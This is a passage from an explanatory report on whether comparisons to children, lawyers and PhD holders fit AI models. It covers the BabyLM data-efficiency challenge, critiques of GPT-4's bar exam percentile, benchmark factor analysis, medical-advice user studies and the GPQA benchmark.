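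However, many of the exceptions are concentrated in tasks that involve following a line, counting partly hidden objects or imagining how something looks from another side. Anyone who wants to use a current model for such work has good reason to test it first, even if it has excellent exam results. This advice is more useful than the paradox because it is about specific tasks.

Some reversals are temporary. In July 2026 OpenAI had a model that could settle an old mathematical conjecture but did badly at games that ordinary people learn in a few minutes. By September the model's successor was better than most people at both. Mental rotation has been a weakness for longer. Neither the age at which children learn a task nor the task's evolutionary history predicts which gaps will close first.

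This makes an age label go out of date sooner for an AI model than it usually does for a child. A teacher who learns that a pupil reads like a seven-year-old can still use that information a few months later. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6, from July, at 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. Less than two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, even on the harder of the two setups.

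## Training language models on as many words as a child hears

Researchers also train language models on about as many words as a child hears by a certain age, then measure what the models can do. Here the age describes the amount of training text, not the model's abilities. The label is still accurate if a model trained on as many words as a twelve-year-old has heard fails a test that twelve-year-olds pass. The failure shows that the model learns less from the same number of words than a child does, or that children learn from something besides words.

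Linguists have argued for decades about how much of grammar is innate. Noam Chomsky pointed out that the sentences a child hears are compatible with infinitely many grammars, yet children who grow up with the same language learn much the same grammar. He concluded that they must be born with constraints on possible grammars. A model that learned grammar without such constraints, from only as many words as a child hears, would be evidence against his conclusion.

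### How many words children and models get

In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) use an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. Over the twelve years before adolescence, that comes to 24 to 84 million words, which they round up to 100 million.

A total of 100 million words corresponds only very roughly to an age. A child who hears 7 million words a year needs about 14 years to hear that many, and one who hears 2 million a year needs 50. Researchers often use a smaller amount, 10 million words, which takes a child between about one and a half and five years to hear.

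The estimate counts all the speech around a child, including adults talking to each other. The amount of speech addressed to the child can differ tenfold or more between cultures and social groups. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) mentions the Tsimane, who live by foraging and farming and address very little speech to their children. Estimates of the total also differ. The paper puts the number of words a child has heard by age five at about 50 million, but 7 million a year would give only 35 million.

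The gap between children and ordinary language models is far larger than any of these differences. BabyLM's website gives the example of Chinchilla, an older model trained on 1.4 trillion words, more than 10,000 for every word a thirteen-year-old has heard. *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026) puts the ratio for today's models at 10,000 to 100,000. If the child has heard 100 million words, the model has been trained on 1 to 10 trillion.

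Developers usually report training data in tokens, the pieces into which a model's software splits text. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) points out that one word can be several tokens. If the average word takes 1.3 tokens, 2 trillion tokens are about 1.5 trillion words, which hardly changes a comparison with a child. The difference between tokens and words matters more in a competition with a fixed limit on training data.

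### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM is a yearly competition, first held in 2023, to train the best language model on a limited number of words. The Strict track allows 100 million words and the Strict-Small track 10 million. The organizers count words separated by spaces to keep the limits fair, and adjust the count for languages such as Chinese.

The best-known test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. A simple pair of this kind would be:

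- The keys to the cabinet are on the table.
- The keys to the cabinet is on the table.

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. The model gets the pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. In this example, a model that only tracked neighboring words would probably fail, because "cabinet is" is more common than "cabinet are".

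For comparison, 20 paid adults each judged 335 pairs. Individually, they chose the intended sentence about 89% of the time, which is the figure the competition uses. Bazin and colleagues note that the adults' combined judgments scored 96%.

Warstadt and colleagues report these scores from the first round, with Meta's much larger Llama 2 for comparison:

| Model | Training text | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
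| OPT-125M, the organizers' best baseline | 10 million words | 63% |
| OPT-125M | 100 million words | 75% |
| ELC-BERT, winner of both tracks | 10 million words | 80% |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 85% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion tokens | 84% |

ELC-BERT's main novelty was that each layer could use the output of all earlier layers. It matched Llama 2 on BLiMP with a tiny fraction of the text, so the benchmark can't measure much of what models learn from the extra text, such as world knowledge. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reported that models were still close to guessing on a test of such knowledge.

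Thirteen of the 31 teams in 2023 gave their models simple text first and harder text later, roughly as children get it. Most of these attempts brought no consistent improvement.

GPT-BERT won both text tracks in 2024. It learned to predict the next word from the words before it and to fill in a missing word from the words on either side. It got 86% of the pairs right when trained on 100 million words and 81% when trained on 10 million. The 86% was 2.5 percentage points below an individual adult's score and about 10 points below the score for the adults' combined judgments.

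In 2025 the BabyLM Challenge organizers gave separate prizes for language tasks and for resemblance to people. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a diffusion model, which learns by restoring hidden words, won the language prize in the Strict track, averaging 58.4. The best of the organizers' own retrained versions of GPT-BERT scored 63.0. The Strict-Small winner, AMLM-Hard-Decay, focused its training on words it predicted badly and scored 58.3, against 57.3 for the baselines.

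The 2026 round added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the best leaderboard scores in early May, before the deadline, were 81% on the English pairs, 82% on the Dutch and 79% on the Chinese. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) describes a later Strict entry that ranked sixth of 55 at the time of writing. The model processes word meanings and the relations between words partly in separate components. The idea came partly from seven-month-old babies, who can recognize a pattern such as ABA in syllables they have never heard before. In tests with 10 million words, this design beat comparable standard models on BLiMP.

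After the first round, Warstadt and colleagues thought human-level results were likely within a few years. GPT-BERT's 86% from 2024 was still the best BLiMP score in Bazin and colleagues' comparison, which included the 2025 winners.

### Reading the same text 450 times

The early winners stayed within the word limit but trained on the same words many times. ELC-BERT made more than 450 passes over its 100 million words, a total of about 45 billion. A child who heard 7 million words a year would need more than 6,000 years to hear that many. In the Strict-Small track, the model made over 2,000 passes.

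The organizers at first defended repetition by pointing out that people can also learn from replaying memories. Bazin and colleagues object that this assumes a lot about how children learn grammar. Remembering a few conversations is also very different from rereading every sentence hundreds of times.

Since 2025 the rules have limited total exposure to 1 billion words in the Strict track and 100 million in Strict-Small, which usually allows ten passes through the training text. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain that hundreds of passes are implausible for a child and give teams with more computers an advantage. A child who hears 7 million words a year would still need more than 140 years to reach the Strict limit.

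The limit seems to have made a difference. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports that the official GPT-BERT baseline for 10 million words scored 72% on BLiMP in July 2026, whereas GPT-BERT scored 81% in 2024. Repetition may not explain the whole drop, because the training text also differed. The 2024 winner was trained on a custom mix, only about a tenth of which was speech addressed to children.

### Grammar that children rarely hear

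An average over many kinds of pairs can hide the cases that matter most to Chomsky's argument. To turn "The dog that is barking can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can", the main clause's auxiliary verb, to the front: "Can the dog that is barking swim?" A child who had learned to move the first auxiliary verb would say "Is the dog that barking can swim?" Short questions like "Can the dog swim?" fit both rules, and children seldom hear the longer ones that fit only the correct rule.

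Bazin and colleagues review several tests of such constructions. In one, models trained on about 10 million words of conversations with children did not learn the right rule for forming questions. In another, a small GPT-2 model got 65% of the pairs right and scored little better than chance on forming questions. Training it on 50 million words did not fix this. Children, by contrast, process grammar much like adults by about age five.

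The kind of text also matters less than one might expect. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children did as well on BLiMP as those trained on the same amount of text from Wikipedia. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites similar research in which child-directed speech did not consistently help models learn English, French or German grammar.

Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learn differently from children. The evidence is suggestive, but psychologists disagree about how much children need speech addressed to them. Tsimane children learn to talk while hearing very little of it. BLiMP may also not test what such speech helps children learn, such as the names of things in the room.

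### The order in which models learn

Researchers can compare the order in which children and models learn words by testing a model at intervals during training. For each word they calculate its surprisal:

s = −ln p

Here p is the probability the model gives the word in its context. If a model early in training gives "ball" a probability of 0.001 after "She threw the", the word's surprisal is 6.9. If the probability later rises to 0.2, the surprisal falls to 1.6. Using a method by Chang and Bergen, Charpentier and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to these values and work out from it when the model learned each word. They then correlate these times with the ages at which children learn the same words.

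The competition's human-likeness score combines this correlation with other measures, such as how well surprisal predicts the time people spend reading a word. The highest score in 2025 was 31.5, where 100 would be a perfect match. It went to MoEP, a Strict-Small entry that did especially well on the order of words. AMLM-Hard-Decay won the language prize in the same track but scored only 8.4, below all seven baselines. Learning more language than its rivals from the number of words a child hears therefore doesn't guarantee that a model learns more like a child.

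The models' scores on BLiMP, a test of grammar, rose steadily during training, but the models did not improve on the past tense of invented verbs, such as "veeded" for "veed", for the first 10 to 50 million words. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that the models may at first have memorized forms or overused a rule.

Bazin and colleagues found that models trained on 10 million words and on 100 million words tended to be weak in the same areas. Children, by contrast, go on to master difficult constructions after easy ones. But most of these comparisons use separately trained models, so they are weaker evidence about the order in which models learn than repeated tests of a single model would be.

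### BabyReasoningBench

Dhole (2026) tested whether models trained on this much text can also reason. His *BABYREASONINGBENCH* turns 19 classic experiments with children into multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.2 wrote 11 questions for each experiment, and Dhole checked and edited them. He gave the questions to two of BabyLM's GPT-2 baselines and counted the answer with the highest probability as the model's choice.

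The model trained on 10 million words got 52.2% right and the one trained on 100 million got 53.6%. That is 109 and 112 of the 209 questions, so ten times as much text brought only three more correct answers. The results for individual tasks changed much more:

| Task | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Physical cause and effect | 64% | 100% |
| If A > B and B > C, is A > C? | 9% | 36% |
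| Whether moving objects changes their number | 100% | 55% |
| Working out what causes what | 82% | 18% |
| False belief, Sally–Anne story | 64% | 64% |
| False belief, another story about a moved object | 36% | 64% |

Each question is worth nine percentage points, so small differences mean little. A model with a true accuracy of 50% would often score 36% or 64% on a task. The drop from 82% to 18% is less likely to be due to chance, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the larger model lost an ability. The wording of the questions may have suited one model better than the other.

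No children answered these questions, so the scores can't be turned into ages. Many four-year-olds pass the Sally–Anne test, for instance, but psychologists usually act it out for them with dolls. Reading the story as text is a different task, and most four-year-olds couldn't do it.

### Children also see, act and get answers

A transcript leaves out most of what happens around a child. Tan and colleagues, who compared vision-language models with children on LEVANTE-bench, point out that language models get much more language than people but much less of every other kind of data.

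BabyLM's organizers have tried to add some of this. The 2024 and 2025 competitions had a track in which half of the training words came with pictures, but no entry beat the organizers' baselines. The organizers acknowledged in their 2025 findings that the way they supplied the images may have held the models back. Captioned photographs are also a poor substitute for what a toddler sees while someone is talking to her.

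The 2025 round also let models learn from a teacher. In the winning entry, a small model completed stories and a larger one graded them for coherence, readability and creativity. The entry scored 54.4 on the language tasks, compared with 54.1 for that track's baseline and 63.0 for GPT-BERT, which learned from text alone. But a teacher's grades are much more limited than conversation. A parent who hears "doggy" can look where the child is looking and say more about what the dog is doing.

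Children also influence what they learn from. Oppenheimer describes research by the psychologist Chen Yu, who fits toddlers and their parents with eye trackers. When families read picture books together, the children's pointing made a word's meaning clearer than their parents' pointing did. The children learned words more efficiently when they took the lead.

Yu and his colleagues also trained models to recognize objects, using recordings from head cameras worn by either toddlers or their parents. The models trained on the toddlers' recordings did substantially better, probably because toddlers often hold a toy close to their face, so it fills the picture and they see it from many sides. This suggests that some of a child's efficiency comes from collecting better data.

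Head-camera recordings address part of the objection, since they let a model learn from what a child saw. But the model can't turn a toy over or ask what it is called. It learns from what the child's curiosity led them to explore, and doesn't need to be curious itself. Recognizing objects is also only a small part of learning a language.

### What a success would prove

If a model with no built-in grammar read 50 million words once and then formed complex questions as well as a five-year-old, that would prove that the words are enough for at least one kind of learner. Anyone who still thought children needed innate rules of grammar would have to find another argument. BabyLM's results so far fall short of this because the models fail on the constructions that matter most and have read their text many times.

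Even such a success would not show that children learn the same way. Researchers would also want to know whether the model learned words in a similar order, made similar mistakes and learned better from the kinds of speech that help children.

Bazin and colleagues conclude that current models don't refute Chomsky's argument, but that the models' failures don't show innate grammar is necessary either. A better model might succeed with the same words, and children may manage because they can see what people are talking about.

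## Professional exams as evidence of professional competence

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, it reported that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test that nearly everyone in the United States must pass before practicing law. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a score of 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many states use, and places GPT-4 in the "top 10% of test takers". Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 213, at about the 10th percentile. Forbes ran the headline "GPT-4 Beats 90% of Lawyers Trying to Pass the Bar", although most people who take the exam are not yet lawyers.

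### Who the other test-takers were

The organization that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its figure. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to trace it. Katz and colleagues, who had given GPT-4 the exam, mentioned in a footnote that a chart from a recent exam would put its score close to the 90th percentile. Martínez found a chart that fits, from the February 2019 Illinois bar exam, which was then similar to the Uniform Bar Exam. The chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

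It is easier to rank highly on the bar exam in February, because most people who take it then have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 test-takers were repeating the exam. The median score on the 2019 chart was about 264, compared with 282 for a July exam.

Martínez compared GPT-4's score with those of several other groups. Half of the exam's points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from written answers, so he also calculated percentiles for each half.

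| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time test-takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. The last row follows from the one above it. Out of 100 first-time test-takers, about 31 score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62 score below GPT-4. That leaves 31 people who passed with a lower score than GPT-4, out of 69 who passed, or 45%. (The paper's abstract gives 48%, which is the figure in its conversion table for a score of 300.)

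The last two rows are estimates. Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal curve, and for the essays he also assumed that everyone who passed scored at least 135 on that half. Some people pass with weaker essays because they do well on the multiple-choice questions, so GPT-4's essay rank among new lawyers was probably a little higher than the 15th percentile.

GPT-4's essay score of 140 may be too high. Official graders train for the job, follow a detailed guide and don't know whose essay they are reading. Katz and colleagues graded GPT-4's essays themselves by comparing them with good answers that Maryland had published, then had other lawyers check the grades blind. If the true score was nine points lower, GPT-4 would fall below the 5th percentile of those who passed.

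Martínez replicated the multiple-choice score but found that it depended on the prompt. When told only to answer the question, GPT-4 got 71% right, which put it at the 48th percentile of those who passed. When given worked examples and detailed instructions, it got 80% right and reached the 82nd percentile.

According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion. Neither side disputes that GPT-4 passed. It scored 28 points above the usual pass mark, so only serious grading errors could have turned a fail into a pass. The pass mark also stays the same when weaker candidates take the exam, so "passed the bar exam" was a more reliable claim than "top 10%". But people care about the bar exam because of the work lawyers do after passing it.

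### What passing predicts about a person

A new lawyer has usually spent three years in law school. She has probably practiced interviewing clients, seen a case decided by a fact that somebody forgot to mention, and learned when to ask a more experienced colleague. The bar exam tests little of this directly, but passing it is still a sign that she has these skills, because the same training teaches them along with the law. The same is true of medical licensing exams.

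Even for people, the exam is not a very good sample of legal work. Martínez points out that it covers general legal principles and not the law of any particular state, and that lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions in their daily work. Candidates also have little reason to aim higher than a pass, so a lawyer who scored 275 may have stopped studying sooner than one who scored 320.

Psychologists call the degree to which a test score predicts later performance its predictive validity. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, cite research showing that tests of people's cognitive abilities predict how well they do in school and at work. This is harder to measure for a licensing exam, because people who fail are not allowed to practice. Researchers can only compare the work of those who passed, whose scores are closer together,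 and this lowers the correlation:

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Here r is the correlation between exam score and quality of work if every candidate could practice, and r′ is the correlation among those who passed. The ratio u is the spread of scores among those who passed divided by the spread among all candidates. If scores follow a normal curve and 31% of candidates fail, u is about 0.7, and a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.37 among those who passed. So an exam can be reasonably good at keeping out people who would be bad at the work even if its scores correlate only weakly with quality of work among practicing lawyers.

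The correlation, however high, comes from people who prepared for the exam in roughly the same way, so it isn't evidence about a model trained on a large part of the internet. Martínez compares GPT-4 to a candidate taking a closed-book exam with the book open, because its training data included so much legal text. A person's ability to recall an obscure rule about mortgages is evidence of long hours of study, and probably of some experience applying the rule, but a model's recall isn't evidence of either.

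A model can have one ability but lack another, even when the two seem inseparable in people. In Ananya's *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, the computer scientist Nouha Dziri describes experiments in which GPT-4 and other models often could not correctly answer questions about text or images that AI had generated. Dziri calls this a paradox by human standards, since a person has to understand a subject to write correctly about it.

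### Which abilities go together in models

Researchers look for bundles of abilities with factor analysis. They start with a table of many test-takers' scores on many tests and look for a few underlying numbers, called factors, that could account for most of the differences. With a single factor, the model is

x ≈ λf

where x is a test-taker's score on one test, measured in standard deviations from the average, f is the test-taker's level on the factor, and λ (lambda) is the test's loading, which shows how closely scores on that test follow the factor.

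Burnell and colleagues applied this method to 29 language models from 2020 to early 2023 and 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next word. Together the factors explained 82% of the variation in scores. They acknowledge that the statistical fit was poor, as expected with so few models. Two legal tasks were only weakly related to the factors. One was the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, which had a loading of 0.46 on reasoning in one analysis and no clear loading on any factor in the other.

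Training could also improve one ability while weakening another. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting ordinary text.

Studies of newer models more often find one dominant factor. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed the scores of 96 versions of recent models on twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and the largest factor accounted for about three-quarters of their shared variation. The research organization Epoch AI compared a wider range of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. A model that is good at mathematics is therefore usually good at programming too.

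There are exceptions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also finds a general factor, but reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge. Some of its correlations come from as few as five models, so this one could easily be due to chance.

The best evidence that a general factor matters for professional work also comes from Zhu. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid work or tasks that take many steps, such as serving a bank's customers. A model's average score on the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in its score on each of these. This suggests that a buyer choosing between two models can learn a lot from their general scores.

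### Why correlated scores do not reveal an untested skill

In a hypothetical study, five language models take a law exam and then interview clients, and experienced lawyers judge how many interviews each model handles well.

| Model | Exam questions right | Interviews handled well |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% |
| B | 60% | 15% |
| C | 70% | 20% |
| D | 80% | 25% |
| E | 90% | 30% |

The correlation is perfect, and a single factor explains all the variation, but the best model handles fewer than a third of its interviews well. If human candidates who get 90% on the exam handle 85% of their interviews well, anyone who relies on model E's exam result will greatly overestimate how well it handles interviews.

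Factor analysis cannot reveal this problem because researchers convert the scores to standard deviations from the models' own average, which removes information about how good the models are in absolute terms. Model E would be just as far above average if it handled 95% of its interviews well and the others 75% to 90%.

Someone with the whole table could use a sixth model's exam score to predict how it would do in interviews. Zhu predicted scores on the work-like benchmarks this way, using the results of other models that had taken them. Exam scores can therefore help predict how an untested model will do on a task, but only if other models have already tried that task. People who hear that a machine has passed the bar want to know how it will do on tasks that no model has been tested on.

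The scores may also rise together for a reason that has little to do with shared ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on each one separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. But a skill that no customer has asked for and no benchmark measures would improve along with the rest in the deep world, and might not improve at all in the contingent one.

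Epoch AI sees some evidence for the contingent world. After the general factor, the next largest pattern in its data set apart models that were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Most of them were versions of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, had concentrated on programming. The pattern was only borderline significant, though, and Epoch AI does not treat it as strong evidence.

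Sühr and colleagues' point that correlated scores may only reflect model size has since gained some support. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that standard factor models wrongly treat a language model's size as a capability. Zhu found that a model's release date could account for about half the variation in the main factor. Newer models benefit from better data and methods and more computing power, so their scores on unrelated tests would rise together even if the tests measured no common ability.

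*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found a general factor in the benchmark scores of 156 models. The researchers gave ten models and eleven people a test in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid boxes already known to be empty. People's main difficulty was remembering which boxes they had opened, and with a record in front of them they scored 0.98 out of 1. The models always had the record, but several still scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a description in words. A low score would suggest poor memory in a person, but it can't mean that for a model with the full record.

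### What people infer from a correct answer

A client who sees a chatbot explain a point of contract law correctly has to decide whether to trust it with the contract. Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalize from one answer to another, and found pairs of questions on which this kind of judgment fails. In one pair, Llama 2 70B correctly answered a question about what the philosopher David Hume thought morality was based on. People then became more confident that it could say which of two short stories described something clearly wrong, one about stabbing someone and the other about taking away a child's games for skipping school. The model got that question wrong, although a person who has read Hume would get it right.

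To reach their finding that GPT-4 could do worse than weaker models when mistakes matter a lot, the researchers estimated how well people's expectations matched the results of eight models. They gave more or less weight to misplaced trust, depending on how sure a user would want to be before relying on an answer. For a user who wanted to be at least 50% sure, GPT-4 had the best match of the eight, with a score of 0.569. For a user who wanted to be 99% sure, it had the worst, scoring 0.379 against 0.392 for Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model. The gap at 99% is small, and the expectations came from a program trained on people's answers. Still, GPT-4's large advantage at 50% had disappeared, and legal and medical advice often calls for the higher threshold.

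### Medical advice for real users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) tested whether a model's medical knowledge helps the people who ask it for advice. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student suddenly getting a terrible headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then asked 1,298 British adults to imagine themselves in these scenarios, decide what to do and name the conditions they had considered. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever the person would normally use at home, which was often a search engine.

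The models were very good at naming conditions when the researchers gave them the full scenario, but much worse when a member of the public was involved.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Named by the model while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Included in the user's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

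The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using a model. All four groups chose the right course of action about equally often, in roughly 43% of cases. The models alone averaged 56%, so even with all the facts they were far less reliable at choosing a course of action than at naming a relevant condition.

The drop between the first two rows comes largely from missing information. The researchers read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out important details. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. A doctor would have asked about other symptoms, because patients often don't know which ones matter. Medical exam questions don't test this skill, because they already include the relevant facts.

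The drop between the last two rows comes from users failing to pick out the right suggestion. The models named 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only about a third of these were relevant. The advice could also be inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of the same kind of brain hemorrhage in very similar words, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

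Bean and colleagues also checked whether exam scores could have predicted how well people did with a model's help. They selected 236 questions, in the style of medical licensing exams, about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the human pass mark, but their scores on the questions about a scenario were largely unrelated to how well their users did on that scenario. In several cases, a model got more than 80% of the questions right while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

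No group in the study chatted with a doctor, which limits it as a test of the models' professional competence. Some participants would probably have left out symptoms or ignored good advice from a doctor too, especially in a text conversation about an illness they didn't have. The results show that knowing enough medicine to pass an exam was not enough to help these users, but they don't show how much better a human professional would have done by chat.

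The conversations took place between August and October 2024, and models have improved greatly since then. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical exams but say it is unclear whether users will benefit. A developer could find out by repeating the experiment, but it would have to recruit real people. When the researchers had language models play the patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, and their results on each scenario did not predict how real people had done.

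### Psychiatrists and models in a virtual hospital

*MentalHospital* (2026) compares models with professionals on more of the job than an exam covers. Twelve language models, eight human experts and fourteen medical trainees conducted psychiatric consultations in a virtual environment. On five objective measures of clinical competence, the trainees scored on average 27 percentage points higher than Baichuan-M2, the best of the models designed for medicine, and the experts scored 37 points higher.

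Ratings of the consultations gave a more mixed picture:

| Quality rated | Human experts | Best models |
|---|---|---|
| Professional interviewing | 4.25 | 3.72 |
| Clinical notes | 4.01 | 3.89 |
| Rigor of diagnosis | 2.54 | 3.14 |
| Suitability of treatment | 2.96 | 3.48 |
| Empathy expressed in words | 1.22 | 2.16 |

The models did better than the experts at diagnosis and treatment, which are closer to what a written exam tests, and worse at interviewing, where a psychiatrist has to find out what the patient hasn't said. The models also expressed more empathy, which few people would predict from medical exam scores. The experts collected information efficiently but rarely put sympathy into words.

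A clinic could use these results to decide which parts of a consultation to try handing over to a model first. For example, the model might suggest treatments for a psychiatrist to check, while the psychiatrist conducts the interview. The clinic should still run a trial with its own patients, since Bean and colleagues found that simulated users were a poor guide to real ones.

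## PhD-level as a description of scientific ability

Students earn a PhD by doing original research, usually over several years, and writing it up in a thesis. No exam score is enough to get one, so "PhD-level", unlike "passed the bar exam", doesn't refer to a pass mark. However, the main evidence for calling AI models "PhD-level" is a multiple-choice test, the Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark (GPQA).

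### The experts behind GPQA

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes how the test works. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 four-option questions meant to be "Google-proof", so that an intelligent outsider with a search engine would still get them wrong. Other people who had a PhD in the relevant field, or were working toward one, got 65% right. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, nine percentage points better than guessing, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

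Some of the experts in the group that scored 65% were therefore still students. The benchmark catalogue LabIndex lists the group's accuracy as 74% after discounting clear mistakes that the experts later recognized.

The experts answered questions in their own field, whereas a model answers questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A chemist who got 65% in chemistry and, like the outsiders, 34% in physics and biology would average (65 + 34 + 34) / 3, or 44%, on a test with equal numbers of questions from each subject. A model that scored 65% on that test would do much better than she did, even if specialists could match it in their own subjects.

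Developers usually report results on the Diamond set, 198 questions that GPQA's makers selected because the experts who checked them had answered correctly and most of the outsiders had not. This removes many bad questions but makes the human score hard to interpret. LabIndex gives expert accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%, which is below 100% because the makers also included questions that one expert had missed through an obvious mistake. This figure is probably too high, because it comes from the same experts whose answers were used to select the questions, and a question was more likely to be included if one of them guessed correctly.

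Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* instead gives 65% as the experts' score on Diamond, but that figure comes from the complete set. OpenAI separately recruited PhD holders to answer the Diamond questions. They scored just under 70%, according to a news report reproduced in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. Theirs is the fairest of the three figures because, as new recruits, they presumably had no part in selecting the questions.

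### OpenAI's claims for o1 and GPT-5

In September 2024, OpenAI used that figure when it launched o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced that o1 "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA. The post added that this did not make o1 "more capable than a PhD in all respects", only better at some of the problems that a PhD holder should be able to solve.

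The claim was true by OpenAI's own comparison but would have been false if the company had used the score of the experts who checked the questions.

| Test-taker | Score on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| GPT-4, when GPQA came out | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% |
| PhD holders recruited by OpenAI | just under 70% |
| o1 | 77.3% |
| Experts who checked the questions | 81.3% |

The average also hides large differences between subjects. o1 got 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. OpenAI's post doesn't break down the PhD holders' scores by subject. If they did equally well in all three, o1 beat them easily in physics, roughly tied in biology and did worse in chemistry. A more accurate headline would then have been that o1 outperformed PhD holders on physics questions.

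Eleven months later the claim had become much broader. At a briefing before the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, Sam Altman said using it felt "like talking to an expert in any topic, like a PhD-level expert". The BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* also quotes him comparing GPT-3 to a high-school student, although Murati had compared the same model to a toddler. At the launch, he promised "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything, any area you need, on demand", according to PBS's *OpenAI releases hotly anticipated GPT-5 update*. A month earlier, Elon Musk had called his company's chatbot, Grok, "better than PhD level in everything".

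GPT-5 did score higher on GPQA than o1. OpenAI reported 85.7% on GPQA Diamond, and Epoch AI got 84.5% when it ran the test independently. Epoch AI made the same comparison for seven other developers' models and found no significant differences, so there is little reason to suspect that companies inflated their results. But "anything" includes law, history and writing, and a score on questions about three sciences is very weak evidence of ability in those fields.

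The philosopher Carissa Véliz told the BBC that the launch of GPT-5 might be "mostly marketing". The BBC's AI correspondent, who had tried the model early, thought it was more of a gradual improvement than a radical change.

### Near-perfect scores and faulty questions

GPQA can no longer separate the best models. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95.45% in September 2026, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.20% and Grok 4.6 at 94.70%. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

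A score of 95.45% means 189 correct answers out of 198, and some of the nine misses may be due to flawed questions. LabIndex reports an estimate by Epoch AI that about 8% of the Diamond questions, or about 16, may be invalid. If so, a model that misses only nine must have given the official answer to at least seven invalid questions. Random guessing would explain about four of those. The model might also have seen the questions in training or be good at guessing what the writer of a confused question intended, or the estimate might be too high.

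Researchers have looked for the faulty questions by checking where models disagree with the official answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged six of 165 Diamond questions. On these, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones tended to choose the same "wrong" option. This could be because the official answer is wrong or because the option is a good trap, which GPQA's writers were trying to set. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports checking three suspicious questions by hand. One probably had the wrong official answer, one was ambiguous, and one listed the same wrong option twice. The check can't show how common such faults are, because it covered only three questions that already looked suspicious.

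Faults on this scale make it pointless to rank a model at 95% above one at 94%, but they don't cast doubt on the result that models now outscore PhD holders on this test. The gap between 95% and 70% is about 50 questions, far more than are likely to be faulty, based on these studies.

### From exam questions to research

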